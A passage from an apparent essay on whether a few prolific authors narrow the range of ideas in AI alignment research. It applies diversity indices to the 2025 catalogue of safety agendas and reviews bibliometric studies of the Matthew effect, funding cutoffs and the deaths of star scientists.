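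Distances also need to come from the full embeddings. *Journal Maps, Interactive Overlays, and the Measurement of Interdisciplinarity* (2013) took them from a two-dimensional map, but Leydesdorff and colleagues later called this a poor indicator because a flat map distorts distances. The scatter plots that often illustrate studies of alignment research have the same problem. None of these measures shows whether a paper changed what others did next, which the disruption index is meant to measure from citations.

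### An example with 62 agendas

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* offers a good test because it gives the number of papers and posts under each agenda for the year to November 2025. Its rows for companies are not agendas, and its rows for evaluations mostly cover tests of what models can do and how they behave. Without these rows, it has 62 agendas and 589 entries. A work can appear under more than one agenda, so there may be fewer than 589 separate works.

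The largest agenda is sparse coding, which breaks a network's internal activity into components that people can interpret. It has 44 entries, or 7.5% of the total. Reverse engineering, which tries to work out the algorithm that parts of a network carry out, has 33. The three smallest agendas have two entries each. The squares of the 62 counts add up to 8,753, so the effective number of agendas is 589² / 8,753, or 39.6. Restoring the evaluation rows would raise it only to about 42.

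The field looks varied by this measure, but fourteen of the rows are in the review's interpretability section, and someone who regards interpretability as one agenda would merge them. The table shows how much the measured variety depends on such choices.

| Grouping | Agendas | Largest share | Effective number | Entropy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 62 | 7.5% | 39.6 | 49.6 |
| Sparse coding and reverse engineering merged | 61 | 13.1% | 29.8 | 45.3 |
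| Nine theory rows merged | 54 | 11.0% | 27.9 | 39.2 |
| Fourteen interpretability rows merged | 49 | 34.3% | 7.7 | 21.8 |
| Six main sections only | 6 | 37.7% | 3.5 | 4.2 |

Merging two rows out of 62 cuts the effective number by a quarter, and merging all the interpretability rows cuts it by four-fifths. Neither 40 nor 8 is the true number of ideas in alignment research, and either figure means very little without the grouping used to calculate it. A change over time under a fixed grouping can be informative.

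Including distances makes the result depend less on how agendas are divided into rows. Suppose, for illustration, that any two of the fourteen interpretability agendas are 0.2 apart and all other pairs are 1 apart. The Rao-Stirling index is then 0.891 with the rows separate and 0.870 with them merged. The formula 1/(1 − Δ) converts these to effective numbers of 9.2 and 7.7, a far smaller gap than between the plain effective numbers of 39.6 and 7.7. If a cataloguer divides a popular subject very finely, an index with distances largely discounts the extra rows, while the plain effective number counts them as new ideas.

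There is more than one sensible way to judge how close two agendas are. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) regroups the same catalogue by the problem each agenda would help solve. It places 24 agendas under the difficulty of specifying human values and six under corrigibility, the problem of building a system that does not resist shutdown or modification. Text embeddings will usually put two agendas far apart if they share no methods or vocabulary, even when they aim at the same problem.

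### Agendas that depend on a few people

The review names only Steven Byrnes for brain-like AGI safety, which looks for the brain circuits behind social and moral instincts. It names only Abram Demski for tiling agents, the study of how a system could modify itself without becoming misaligned. The learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of what it means for one agent to be aligned with another, has an estimated staff of three, and the review names Vanessa Kosoy, Gergely Szűcs and the pseudonymous Diffractor for it.

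These agendas have 16 entries between them, less than 3% of the total. If all five people stopped and nobody replaced them, the field would lose three of its 62 agendas, but the effective number would fall only from 39.6 to 37.9. A funder who watched only that figure would hardly notice the loss, so it is better to keep a list of small agendas and check each year which are still active.

The named people are not a complete count of those working on each agenda. The review allows for up to five full-time researchers on brain-like AGI safety and up to ten on tiling agents, and according to its *Methodology* page, leaving someone out is not strong evidence about that person's relevance. A short list of names also doesn't always mean that an agenda is fragile. Only two people are listed under written specifications of how models should behave, but Anthropic and OpenAI pay for that work and could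 hire others. The theory agendas have no such employer. Demski is also one of those named for agent foundations, so Demski's departure could weaken two lines of research.

### Maps of the field since 2022

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, made an early attempt to map the field by computer. They collected forum posts, papers, blogs, books and interview transcripts, then analysed the two largest structured sources, which were 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers. They computed an embedding for each text from its title and abstract, or from its opening paragraphs if it had no abstract. To sort the texts into five clusters, they used k-means, a standard procedure that assigns each text to the nearest of five centres and moves the centres until they settle. They named the clusters after looking at who wrote most in each.

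| Cluster | Articles | Most prolific author | Share by the top five authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Armstrong (154) | at most 45% |
| Value alignment | 670 | Armstrong (54) | at most 25% |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Steinhardt (20) | at most 13% |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Levine (55) | at most 29% |
| AI governance | 383 | Kokotajlo (21) | at most 18% |

The last column is the sum of the five authors' totals, so it counts joint articles more than once, and the true shares may be lower. The cluster sizes are also approximate, since they add up to 3,201, 356 more than the two sources contain.

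Tool alignment covers systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models, while agent alignment covers systems that act in an environment. Foundations was the largest cluster and the one that depended most on a few authors. Yet Stuart Armstrong, the most prolific of them, was among the top five authors in four of the five clusters. The 2025 review lists three of the top five in foundations (Demski, John Wentworth and Diffractor) with a different small theory agenda each. Output in that cluster was concentrated, but its leading authors were apparently not all pursuing the same idea, which a map with only five clusters could not show.

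Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of the number of clusters was partly subjective and that similar wording does not imply a shared method or agenda. Their count of articles per researcher is the closest thing to a published count of forum authors. Most researchers had fewer than five articles, while six had more than 60. But the count combines the forum with arXiv, so it doesn't show how concentrated the forum was by itself.

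A map of peer-reviewed work looks very different. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two academic databases in November 2023, added papers by following references from eleven influential ones, and kept 383. The terms in the abstracts formed four clusters: the motives for safety work, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks. Of the eight types of risk they identified, the most common was noise and outliers in data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that modify themselves or resist correction. Such theoretical questions made up most of Kirchner and colleagues' largest cluster but are almost absent here, presumably mainly because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out the forums and most preprints.

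Their 2026 study added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. It compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences and found that 95.4% did not engage substantially with the other field. A language model scored the papers, and its scores agreed only moderately with the researchers' judgments until the researchers reread the disputed cases alongside the model's explanations. The count of 163 exceptions is therefore uncertain, but the broad finding is more secure because 60% of the safety papers and 75% of the ethics papers never mention the other field. Methods that involve the people affected by a system are common in ethics research but almost absent from safety research, a gap that counting existing safety agendas would not reveal.

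Company research also has gaps. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and left ethics and bias largely to universities. Only 4% of company papers dealt with risks that appear once a product is in use, such as misinformation, persuasion, and medical or financial errors.

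That 4% is weaker evidence of neglect than it sounds, because it is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, not just their safety papers, and the universities' figure was only 6%. Companies also published 24 papers on factual and coding errors, compared with the universities' 28, despite publishing less than half as many papers overall. The evidence of neglect is stronger for specific subjects. Strauss and colleagues found six company papers on how models influence people's behaviour, and none from either group on addiction or on users forming relationships with models.

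### What distorts the measures

Most catalogues of alignment agendas come from people inside the field, who draw finer distinctions in the subjects they know best. According to the review's *Methodology* page, an agenda may also rest on "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". If having a well-known leader helps make something an agenda, a link between prominent authors and distinct agendas is partly built into the data. The 2025 categories rely less on charisma than the previous year's, according to the page. The reviewers tried using software to produce the categories instead, but the results were poor.

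They also redraw the categories every year. In 2025 the main division changed from "control" and "understanding" to "black-box" and "white-box", so comparing the number of agendas in 2024 and 2025 would partly measure the reorganisation. Indices that use distances have the same problem. *Interactive Overlays of Journals and the Measurement of Interdisciplinarity* (2013) notes that Rao-Stirling scores are comparable over time only when they use the same map. To measure a trend, researchers should sort the old papers into the new categories and recalculate both years.

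Larger collections look more varied even when the field has not changed. A random sample of 100 of the review's 589 entries covers, on average, about 45 of the 62 agendas, with an effective number of about 30. A sample of 200 covers about 56. The review's collection grew from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025 because, its compilers say, they "looked harder and the field has grown". A rise in the number of agendas over those years would therefore not by itself show that the range of ideas had widened. Milojević's remedy is to compare samples of the same size from each year.

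Old ideas can reappear under new names. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post that traces the field through a list of dated events, found that research directions rarely end and are more often absorbed into others. Reward modelling, which trains a system to predict what people will approve of, has no event of its own in the list after 2017 but continued under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that separate communities can also rediscover each other's concepts without citing them.

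Software that compares wording can also place papers close together when their aims are quite different. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, studied 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. Three annotators labelled what each paper was trying to align, most often as "underspecified", and a separate program grouped the abstracts by their words. The two methods mostly agreed. Where they differed, it was often because papers used the same keywords, such as "values", "safety" and "fairness", with different meanings. A person should therefore check a sample of papers before anyone relies on distances based on wording.

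Every map of the field leaves out unpublished ideas. The review covers papers and posts but not private documents or chat groups, and its compilers say that they mostly capture work "you can write a paper on already". Prolific people put more of their ideas into writing, so any measure based on texts may overstate their share of the field's range. Such measures also miss the unusual ideas that newcomers drop before writing them down because no supervisor or funder shows interest, which is the kind of loss that worries people concerned about dominant authors. Interviewing researchers who changed subject or left the field, and reading rejected grant applications, would recover some of these ideas.

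## Whether early success brings later success

Whether concentration deprives a field of good ideas depends on how the leading authors came to lead. If they lead because their ideas are better, readers and funders lose little by favouring them, and a newcomer with an equally good idea can expect the same attention. But if an early success brought them readers and money, which then brought further successes, other people with equally good ideas may have received neither. Most rankings of authors probably reflect both ability and accumulated advantage.

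### Merton's argument

*The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), by the sociologist Robert Merton, draws mainly on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates. Merton named the effect after a verse in Matthew's gospel in which those who already have receive more. The laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work. When a famous and an unknown scientist write a paper together, readers remember the famous name, and the famous one also usually gets the recognition if the two make the same discovery independently. Merton trusted this testimony because the laureates had benefited from the effect and had no grievance, but interviews cannot show how large the effect is.

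A shortage of places adds to the problem. The French Academy has only forty seats, and Descartes and Rousseau never held one. Merton called their position "the 41st chair". Any prize with a fixed number of winners can turn a tiny difference in merit, or none at all, into a large difference in standing.

Merton also thought that the effect might help science, even though it is unfair to individuals. Scientists can read only a small fraction of what their colleagues publish. In a survey that Merton cites, about half of the research reports in the main psychology journals each reached at most 1% of psychologists within a couple of months, and readers chose 15 to 23% of articles based on who wrote them. A well-known name can therefore draw attention to a finding that nobody would otherwise notice. A leading figure can also bring scattered ideas together, as Freud did with ideas that other scientists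 had largely reached on their own.

The benefit disappears when people judge work by its author's name instead of its content. A committee of the British Association once rejected a manuscript by Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing from it, then found merit in it after learning he had written it. Merton admitted that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees do this.

His defence of the effect is strongest when several people have the same idea, because readers learn of the idea whichever person they notice. It is much weaker when the unknown scientist has a different idea, which is the case that matters for the range of ideas in a field.

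### How equal starters end up unequal

Price, who proposed the square-root law, later built a model in which success breeds success. Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), assumed that a success raises the chance of another, while a failure carries no penalty. In the version he thought close to real authorship, every author has written one paper and owns an urn with one red ball and two black ones. The model then runs as follows:

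1. The author draws a ball at random.
2. If it is red, the author writes another paper, puts the ball back with an extra red one, and draws again.
3. If it is black, the author stops publishing.

An author with k papers has a k/(k + 2) chance of writing another. The chance is a third after one paper, a half after two and nine-elevenths after nine.

Suppose that 990 authors start with identical urns. On average, 660 of them stop after one paper and 330 write a second. Half of those 330 stop there. Of the 165 who write a third paper, 66 stop and 99 go on to a fourth. The final result is:

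| Papers each | Authors | Papers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 660 | 660 |
| 2 | 165 | 330 |
| 3 | 66 | 198 |
| 4 to 9 | 81 | 432 |
| 10 or more | 18 | 360 |

In the model, the most productive tenth of authors write 40% of the papers, and the top 18 people write 18%, although nobody starts with an advantage. Authors with one paper are four times as common as those with two and ten times as common as those with three. Lotka's inverse square law gives four and nine. Price got a closer fit by adjusting the model slightly. For a million authors, the adjusted version predicts that the most prolific will write about 3,400 papers. The highest real total he knew of was 3,904, by the entomologist T. D. A. Cockerell.

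### Why talent fits the same curve

Now suppose that success has no effect on later success. Each author has a constant chance p of writing another paper, determined by ability and persistence. The density of p is 2(1 − p), so three-quarters of authors have a chance below one half and only 1% have a chance above 0.9.

The share of authors who reach at least k papers is then the average of p^(k−1), which equals 2/(k(k + 1)). Price's urns give the same formula, so this model produces the same table. It also reproduces the rising chance of continuing. Nine-elevenths of authors who reach nine papers write a tenth, because most of the less persistent ones have already stopped.

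A table of papers per author therefore cannot separate the two explanations, however accurate it is, and a field that follows Lotka's law may or may not have a Matthew effect. Price reported that authors differ more in how many years they publish than in how fast, but this does not help much either. Some authors who publish for longer may have been more persistent from the start, while others may have stayed because an early success got them a job.

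To separate the explanations, researchers need cases where some people succeeded and others did not for reasons that had little to do with their work. They have approximated such cases by examining what happens to an existing paper when its author's standing changes, and by comparing people who narrowly won a grant with people who narrowly lost.

### Credit for the same paper

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, in *Matthew* (working paper 2012, journal article 2014), used appointments by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to isolate the effect of status. The institute appoints leading American biomedical scientists as investigators, which gives them prestige and a large research budget. An appointment cannot improve a paper that is already in print, so if the paper's citations rise afterward, the most likely reason is that other scientists now see its author differently.

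They followed 424 investigators who joined the institute between 1984 and 2003. For each paper an investigator had published before being appointed, they looked for a twin by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but had not been appointed. The twin had to come from the same journal and year, have a similar number of authors, with the scientist in the same position, and have an almost identical citation record up to the appointment. They found twins for 3,636 of the 7,469 papers.

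The overall effect was small. Averages in the paper imply that the investigators' papers gained about 40 further citations over the next ten years and their twins about 36. Nearly all of the difference came from papers published in the year before the appointment. Those papers received 24 extra citations over the decade, compared with an average total of 68 for their twins. This was enough to move a paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st. In their main comparison, Azoulay and colleagues found no gain for papers two years old or for those at least three years old, though a separate regression suggested some gain for papers five years old.

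Among the recent papers, the gain was about twice as large in less prestigious journals as in more prestigious ones. It was also larger for papers on newer topics, papers that drew on several fields, and younger or less-cited scientists. Readers seem to rely on reputation mostly when they cannot easily judge the work itself.

Less careful comparisons exaggerate the effect. When Azoulay and colleagues compared papers published after the appointment and matched only the scientists' records, the investigators' papers received clearly more citations. Requiring both papers to come from the same journal reduced the difference by more than a third.

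But everyone in the study was already distinguished, so a rise from obscurity might matter more than a step up near the top. Azoulay and colleagues also describe a study of less polished work, in which Timothy Simcoe and David Waguespack looked at proposals for internet standards. The abbreviation "et al." sometimes hid an author's name more or less at random. Hiding a high-status name made people less likely to download the proposal than hiding a low-status one did.

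### Money after a narrow win

Early success may lead to later success more through money than through citations. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied the Dutch research council's Veni grant, which gives recent PhDs €250,000. The council funds applicants whose review scores are above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff have nearly the same scores, so which of them get the grant is close to random.

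| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the council's mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won that grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Within eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, or over twice as much, not counting the Veni grant itself. If ability explained this gap, similar gaps would be just as likely between neighbouring ranks elsewhere on the list, but Bol and colleagues found none. They also found no jump in publications or citations at the funding cutoff, so the first grant led to more money without a measurable improvement in the work.

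Part of the gap arose because earlier losers applied less often. But the figures also imply that, among those who applied, about 44% of earlier winners succeeded, compared with 25% of earlier losers. Reviewers may have counted the first grant in an applicant's favour, or the grant may have given winners time to write a better proposal.

Evidence from more funders points to a smaller effect. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, examined fourteen programmes from six funders in Europe and North America. Across all applicants, 26% of those with early funding won a later grant, compared with 15% of those without. Among those near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap that could be due to chance. Most of these programmes had no strict cut-off score, so the comparison was less exact than the Dutch one.

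Traag and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the applicants, including those far from the line. In the model, earlier funding made people more likely to apply again but did not reliably raise their review scores. An average applicant had a 36% chance of applying again within five years with earlier funding, compared with 29% without it. This evidence supports discouragement more strongly than favouritism among reviewers as a cause.

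In an apparent counterexample, *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) found that applicants who narrowly lost and later applied again went on to have more highly cited work than narrow winners, as if rejection had helped them. Traag and colleagues found the same pattern in their data but think selection explains it, because rejected applicants with highly cited work are especially likely to return. The difference disappeared when they included the people who never came back. Studying only the people who stayed could therefore make rejection look harmless.

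### Inequality over a career

If each success makes the next one easier, inequality in output among people who start their careers together should grow over time. Fixed differences in speed would not have this effect. Someone who writes four papers a year will have four times as many as someone who writes one, whether after ten years or thirty, so the Gini coefficient of their totals will stay about the same.

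Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, applied this test in October to 26,876 Brazilian researchers who had held a competitive national fellowship. They grouped the researchers by years since their doctorate. The Gini coefficient for publications was around 0.4 and rose steadily by 0.019 per decade. The coefficient for the number of different co-authors was higher, around 0.6, but it fell between 10 and 20 years after the doctorate, rose until 30 and then levelled off. Advantage therefore seems to accumulate more in publications than in the number of co-authors.

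Publication inequality rose slowly, by about 0.06 over thirty years. Frota and colleagues think their sample understates the rise, because everyone in it had won a fellowship partly for their output. The pattern differs by subject. In the applied social sciences, inequality of co-authors rose more clearly than inequality of publications.

The test is evidence against fixed differences in speed as the explanation for rising inequality, but it doesn't rule out differences in persistence. If some researchers slow down in mid-career and others don't, inequality rises even when success brings no reward. The study also compares different people at each career stage, so a change between generations could look like a change over a career. Following the same people over time would rule out generational change but not differences in persistence.

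### What carries over to alignment research

None of these studies covers alignment researchers, so applying them to the field is an inference. The citation evidence suggests that reputation matters more in alignment than it did among the biomedical scientists. Much alignment work is new, crosses several fields, appears without review and is hard to test, which is close to the conditions in which Azoulay and colleagues found the largest effects. The field's small size is a reason to expect a weaker effect, since readers can follow a larger share of what a few hundred people write and have less need to choose what to read by the author's name.

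A few early writers also gave alignment much of its vocabulary. Being early is an advantage in its own right, because later authors use the terms readers already know, whether or not other terms would have served better. If Merton was right about Freud, the shared vocabulary probably helped the field at first by showing scattered people that they were working on the same problem. It may hinder anyone whose problem doesn't fit the terms, because they have more to explain and readers may mistake their idea for a familiar one. But critics of an idea use its name too, so a shared vocabulary does not require shared conclusions. The size of either effect is unknown.

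The inference about funding is somewhat better supported, because the discouragement effect appeared across several countries and many programmes. The effect may be stronger in alignment, where one foundation probably supplies most of the philanthropic money and rejected applicants have few other funders to apply to.

Funders and training programmes could test this with records they may already have, by comparing applicants who scored just above and just below the cutoff. They would check several years later who was still in the field and whether they were still pursuing the ideas they had applied with. On the forums, a researcher could take posts written before the writer joined a well-known laboratory, match them with posts by others that had the same karma at the time, and see which ones readers returned to. Experiments that assign early votes at random would give even cleaner evidence.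 The main obstacle is that a single fellowship round may have only a few dozen applicants near the cutoff, too few to detect even a gap as large as the Dutch one with much confidence. Several programmes would therefore have to pool their records.

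## Whether dominant authors narrow what others study

An early success can make someone a field's leading author without changing what anyone else studies. To find out whether leading authors narrow a field, researchers need to know what others would have studied without them. Comparing fields with and without dominant authors cannot answer this, because narrow fields may be easier to dominate. The best evidence comes from biomedicine, where economists have examined how research areas changed after a leading scientist died.

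### After a star's death

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, followed the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They classed scientists as stars if they had exceptional citations, grants or patents, belonged to a national academy, or won a major award early or midway through their careers. About 5% of life scientists qualified. The stars who died had a median age of 61 at death and had published 138 papers on average.

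Most stars worked in several small subfields. To identify these, Azoulay and colleagues took the papers each star published as last author, the usual position for the head of a laboratory, in the last five years of life. For each paper, they searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for others on the same subject. PubMed's software compares keywords and the words in titles and abstracts but does not use citations or co-authorship, so a subfield could include people with no connection to the star. This produced 3,076 subfields, with an average of 76 papers each by the year the star died.

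They compared these with 31,142 subfields built in the same way around papers by stars who were still alive. The paired papers came from the same journal and year, had similar numbers of authors and citations, and were written by stars of similar age. The two groups of subfields followed the same trend until the star died. The table shows how the yearly number of papers, excluding the stars' own, changed after the death relative to subfields whose star survived. "Non-collaborators" are people who had never written a paper with the star.

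| Papers in the subfield | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| All authors | +5% |
| Past co-authors of the star | −21% |
| Non-collaborators | +9% |
| Non-collaborators, top 1% of papers by citations | +38% |
| Non-collaborators, bottom quarter by citations | −3% |
| Non-collaborators, papers citing other work in the subfield | −2% |
| Non-collaborators, papers citing none of it | +14% |

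The changes of 5%, −3% and −2% could be due to chance. The others are too large for that to be likely.

Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, usually established researchers from other subjects. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on ideas from outside it and cited more recent sources. Their papers did not overturn the earlier work, as measured by the disruption index.

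The effect is modest in absolute terms. Non-collaborators published about 3.3 papers a year in the average subfield, so a 9% rise means one extra paper every three and a half years, or about two a year across all of an average star's subfields. But the effect kept growing after the star's death, and the number of highly cited papers grew fastest.

Two rival explanations fit the results poorly. One is that obituaries and memorial meetings drew people to the star's subject. Those people would probably cite the star, but the number of papers that did not cite the star grew by 16%, twice as much as the number that did. The other is that stars who expected to die chose their successors, but non-collaborators' papers also increased after sudden deaths.

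Newcomers may have come partly because funding became available. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, fell by 23% for past co-authors and rose by 12% for non-collaborators. However, Azoulay and colleagues counted a grant only if a paper in the subfield acknowledged it, so the shift in grants may reflect the shift in who was publishing.

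The results also do not show whether stars narrow science as a whole. The newcomers did not publish more in total. They wrote more in the dead star's subfields and less in others, so those other subfields may have lost ideas. Nobody has measured the net effect on the range of ideas across biomedicine.

### Deterrence and gatekeeping

Newcomers might stay away from a star's subject because gatekeepers, the people who decide which proposals are funded, which papers are published or who is hired, keep them out. A gatekeeper who favours familiar ideas can narrow a field without writing anything. Azoulay and colleagues found that few of the stars held such positions. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH review panel and another three edited a journal.

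The researchers concluded that outsiders mostly chose to stay out of a star's field. A scientist choosing a new problem may expect a famous specialist to solve it first, or expect readers to prefer the specialist's answer. If so, more eminent stars should have deterred more people. After the death of a star with above-median citations, the number of papers by non-collaborators rose by 13%, compared with 4% for less-cited stars. The gap was wider when they ranked stars by funding (18% against 1%).

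A star's co-authors can also act as gatekeepers, even after the star dies. Azoulay and colleagues tested this for the more-cited half of the stars, dividing their subfields by how much power the co-authors had and how closely knit each subfield was.

| Measure before the death | Change in non-collaborators' papers, lower group | Change, higher group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of co-authors on NIH review panels | +14% | −8% |
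| Editorials written by co-authors, a sign of editing a journal | +16% | +9% |
| Co-authors' share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |
| Similarity of the subfield's papers | +22% | +7% |
| Share of references that stay within the subfield | +17% | +10% |
| Tendency of co-authors to work with one another | +14% | +7% |

In every row, fewer outsiders arrived where the star's associates had more control over money and journals, or where the subfield was more uniform. But many of these differences could be due to chance. The −8%, for example, comes from only about a tenth of the subfields, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 23% to a rise of 11%.

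These comparisons are also correlations, because a star's death is close to random but the number of friends a star has on review panels is not. Stars with many such friends may work on older or more expensive subjects that would have attracted few newcomers anyway. The evidence that a star's presence discourages outsiders is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that the star's associates block them.

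### What co-authors lose

An earlier study of deaths shows that scientists benefit from having a star co-author. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2010) examined 112 stars who died suddenly at 67 or younger. It matched their co-authors with similar scientists whose own star co-author had survived. After the death, the co-authors' output, weighted towards papers in highly cited journals, fell by 5 to 8%. The fall took three or four years to become clear, and output never recovered.

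The co-authors' losses could have happened because the star had been getting them grants and introductions, or giving them ideas. In this earlier study, Azoulay and colleagues found that the losses were no larger when the star, or the star's other co-authors, had sat on NIH panels, which suggests that access to money was not the main reason. Former trainees did not lose more than other co-authors. The losses were larger, at about 12%, for co-authors whose work was closest in subject to the star's. They were also larger when the star was highly cited, but not when the star was especially well funded.

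The results therefore suggest that co-authors mainly lost a source of ideas. The economists called their case circumstantial and could not test whether stars had influenced journal editors on their co-authors' behalf.

The 5 to 8% fall covers everything the co-authors published, while the 21% fall in the later study covers only the star's subfields. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that many co-authors changed subject rather than just publishing less. A star can apparently keep some researchers working on a subject while discouraging others from joining it. Whether the subject narrows depends on which group has more varied ideas. In the life sciences, the newcomers' papers drew on sources that the subfield had not been using, and many became highly cited.

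### Imitation among people who cite superstars

Authors can also narrow a field if other people copy them, even when nobody feels deterred or shut out. Kelty, Baten and colleagues (2023) looked for this in physics in *Don't follow the leader*. They collected 250,628 abstracts from American Physical Society journals and defined a superstar as an author in the top 0.1% by h-index. The cutoff was an h-index of 21, which requires at least 21 papers with at least 21 citations each, and 303 of 292,394 authors reached it.

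Kelty and colleagues measured innovation by counting the pairs of terms in each abstract that no earlier abstract in the collection had combined, excluding pairs that were probably accidental. Superstars scored about ten times as high as other authors. Their references were also 20% more diverse in subject, and the papers citing them were 15% more diverse.

The tenfold gap probably overstates the difference in originality. New pairs become rarer as a literature grows, because earlier authors have already used the obvious ones. Superstars need time to build citations, so they are likely to have started earlier, when new pairs were easier to find. The collection also covers under 40% of the society's papers and none from other publishers, so some pairs that look new will have appeared elsewhere. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that the most prominent physicists merely repeat themselves.

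Among the people who cited each superstar, Kelty and colleagues then compared the 10% who did so most often with the half who did so least, usually only once. Papers by the frequent citers received about 40% more citations and were 8% more alike in subject. The researchers interpreted the similarity as redundancy.

However, people who often cite a physicist usually work on the same problems as that physicist, while people who cite a paper once may work on anything. The frequent citers of an ordinary specialist would probably resemble one another too. Kelty and colleagues did not make that comparison, so the 8% could reflect imitation, a shared subject, or both. It is also small, given how much the groups differ in how closely they follow one person's work.

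Their account of innovation among these citers is inconsistent. In the abstract of the January 2023 preprint (a journal version followed in 2025), they write that connection to superstars comes "at a cost of lower innovation". In the results, they call the output of the groups that cite superstars most "modestly more innovative" than the rest. When they compare individual authors, innovation stays flat overall as authors cite superstars more often, but it falls in the papers those authors write without a superstar.

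Kelty and colleagues compared two groups of scientists. "Early collaborators" wrote at least half of their papers with superstars during their first five years. "Early innovators" neither worked with superstars nor cited them, and were in the top 10% for innovation. The early innovators remained more innovative throughout their careers, but Kelty and colleagues had selected only that group for innovation, so the gap may have nothing to do with superstars. A fairer test would compare people who were equally innovative before some of them began working with superstars.

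In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Independent Thinkers and Scientific Progress*, Plonka (2024) repeated part of the study in computer science, the field closest to most alignment research. Using a random tenth of the papers in a large database, Plonka found that superstars scored 135% higher than other authors for innovation, compared with about 900% higher in physics. Authors who cited superstars in more than 80% of their papers scored about half as high as those who did so in fewer than 20%. Removing papers coauthored with superstars made little difference.

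The decline is clearer than in physics, but the sampling weakens the evidence for it. The average author had fewer than two papers in the sample, so many of the percentages come from one or two papers. Innovation scores also fell from year to year, while the number of superstar papers available to cite rose. Authors who published later would therefore tend to cite superstars more and score lower, even if nobody influenced them. Plonka also suggested that people who frequently cite superstars may simply work on popular subjects. The thesis did not repeat the test of how alike their papers are.

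One experiment avoids these problems by assigning people at random. ROC HCI's *Creativity in Dynamic Social Networks*, a summary of research by a group that includes some of Kelty's co-authors, describes a study of 312 people in which the researchers used popularity signals to control how much attention the best performers received. Spreading some of that attention to others made the network more creative, because people still got stimulating ideas but repeated one another less. Spreading it very widely reduced creativity by narrowing the range of ideas people saw. This suggests that moderate concentration may be better than either extreme, but a short creativity exercise is a poor model of research, where people can spend years on an idea and their careers depend on the choice.

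### Shared methods and fixed canons

Concentrated authorship may also affect whether a field's results are right. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) checked 51,292 claims from 3,363 articles against a separate programme of large-scale experiments. Each claim was that a particular drug or chemical changes the activity of a particular gene. Claims held up less often when they came from centralised communities, in which the same authors contribute to many of the papers and use similar methods.

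The likely reason is that repeated findings by overlapping teams provide less independent evidence than they appear to. If one laboratory's method has a flaw, five papers that use it may all contain the same error. Centralised communities may also differ in other ways, such as by studying genes that are harder to measure. The evidence on communities comes from a minority of the claims, because at least 74% had only one published finding and so can't show whether independent teams agree.

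The study measured reliability, not the range of ideas, but a mistaken result that several papers seem to confirm can persuade people to abandon an alternative too early. This could happen in alignment research if one group's test for deception in a model became standard and most follow-up papers came from the same group's students. Checking for such mistakes would be harder than in biomedicine, because alignment has no independent set of experiments that covers most of its claims.

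Reading habits can narrow a field even if no author seeks influence. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Chu and Evans analysed 90 million papers and argued that large fields tend to stagnate. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by an immunologist, summarises their finding that as the number of papers in a field grows, new ones become less likely to attract attention. Researchers who cannot keep up with the literature fall back on well-known works, which form a canon that becomes difficult to challenge.

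*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* describes a similar finding from a study of 250 fields, probably an earlier version of the same research. Well-known work at first attracts more attention, as in the Matthew effect, and then attention becomes fixed as the yearly number of papers grows. Narrow research may also have causes other than dominant authors. The paper itself is about biologists' continued neglect of promising human genes that they could study with existing technology. Possible reasons include how much is already known about a gene, which laboratory materials are available, and which subjects are safest for a junior researcher's career.

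Reading overload is a weaker explanation in a field of a few hundred people. Spending ten minutes on each of the 589 entries in the 2025 catalogue of alignment agendas would take about 100 hours. In a field with 50,000 papers a year, doing the same for one year's papers would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Alignment researchers can still notice a good paper by an unknown author, at least within their own agenda.

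This advantage may not last as AI safety papers multiply at machine-learning conferences, where reviewers and readers also have to keep up with the rest of machine learning. An interpretability paper may therefore face the competition for attention that Chu and Evans describe, while a forum post on agent foundations does not.

### A small field with a few prolific authors

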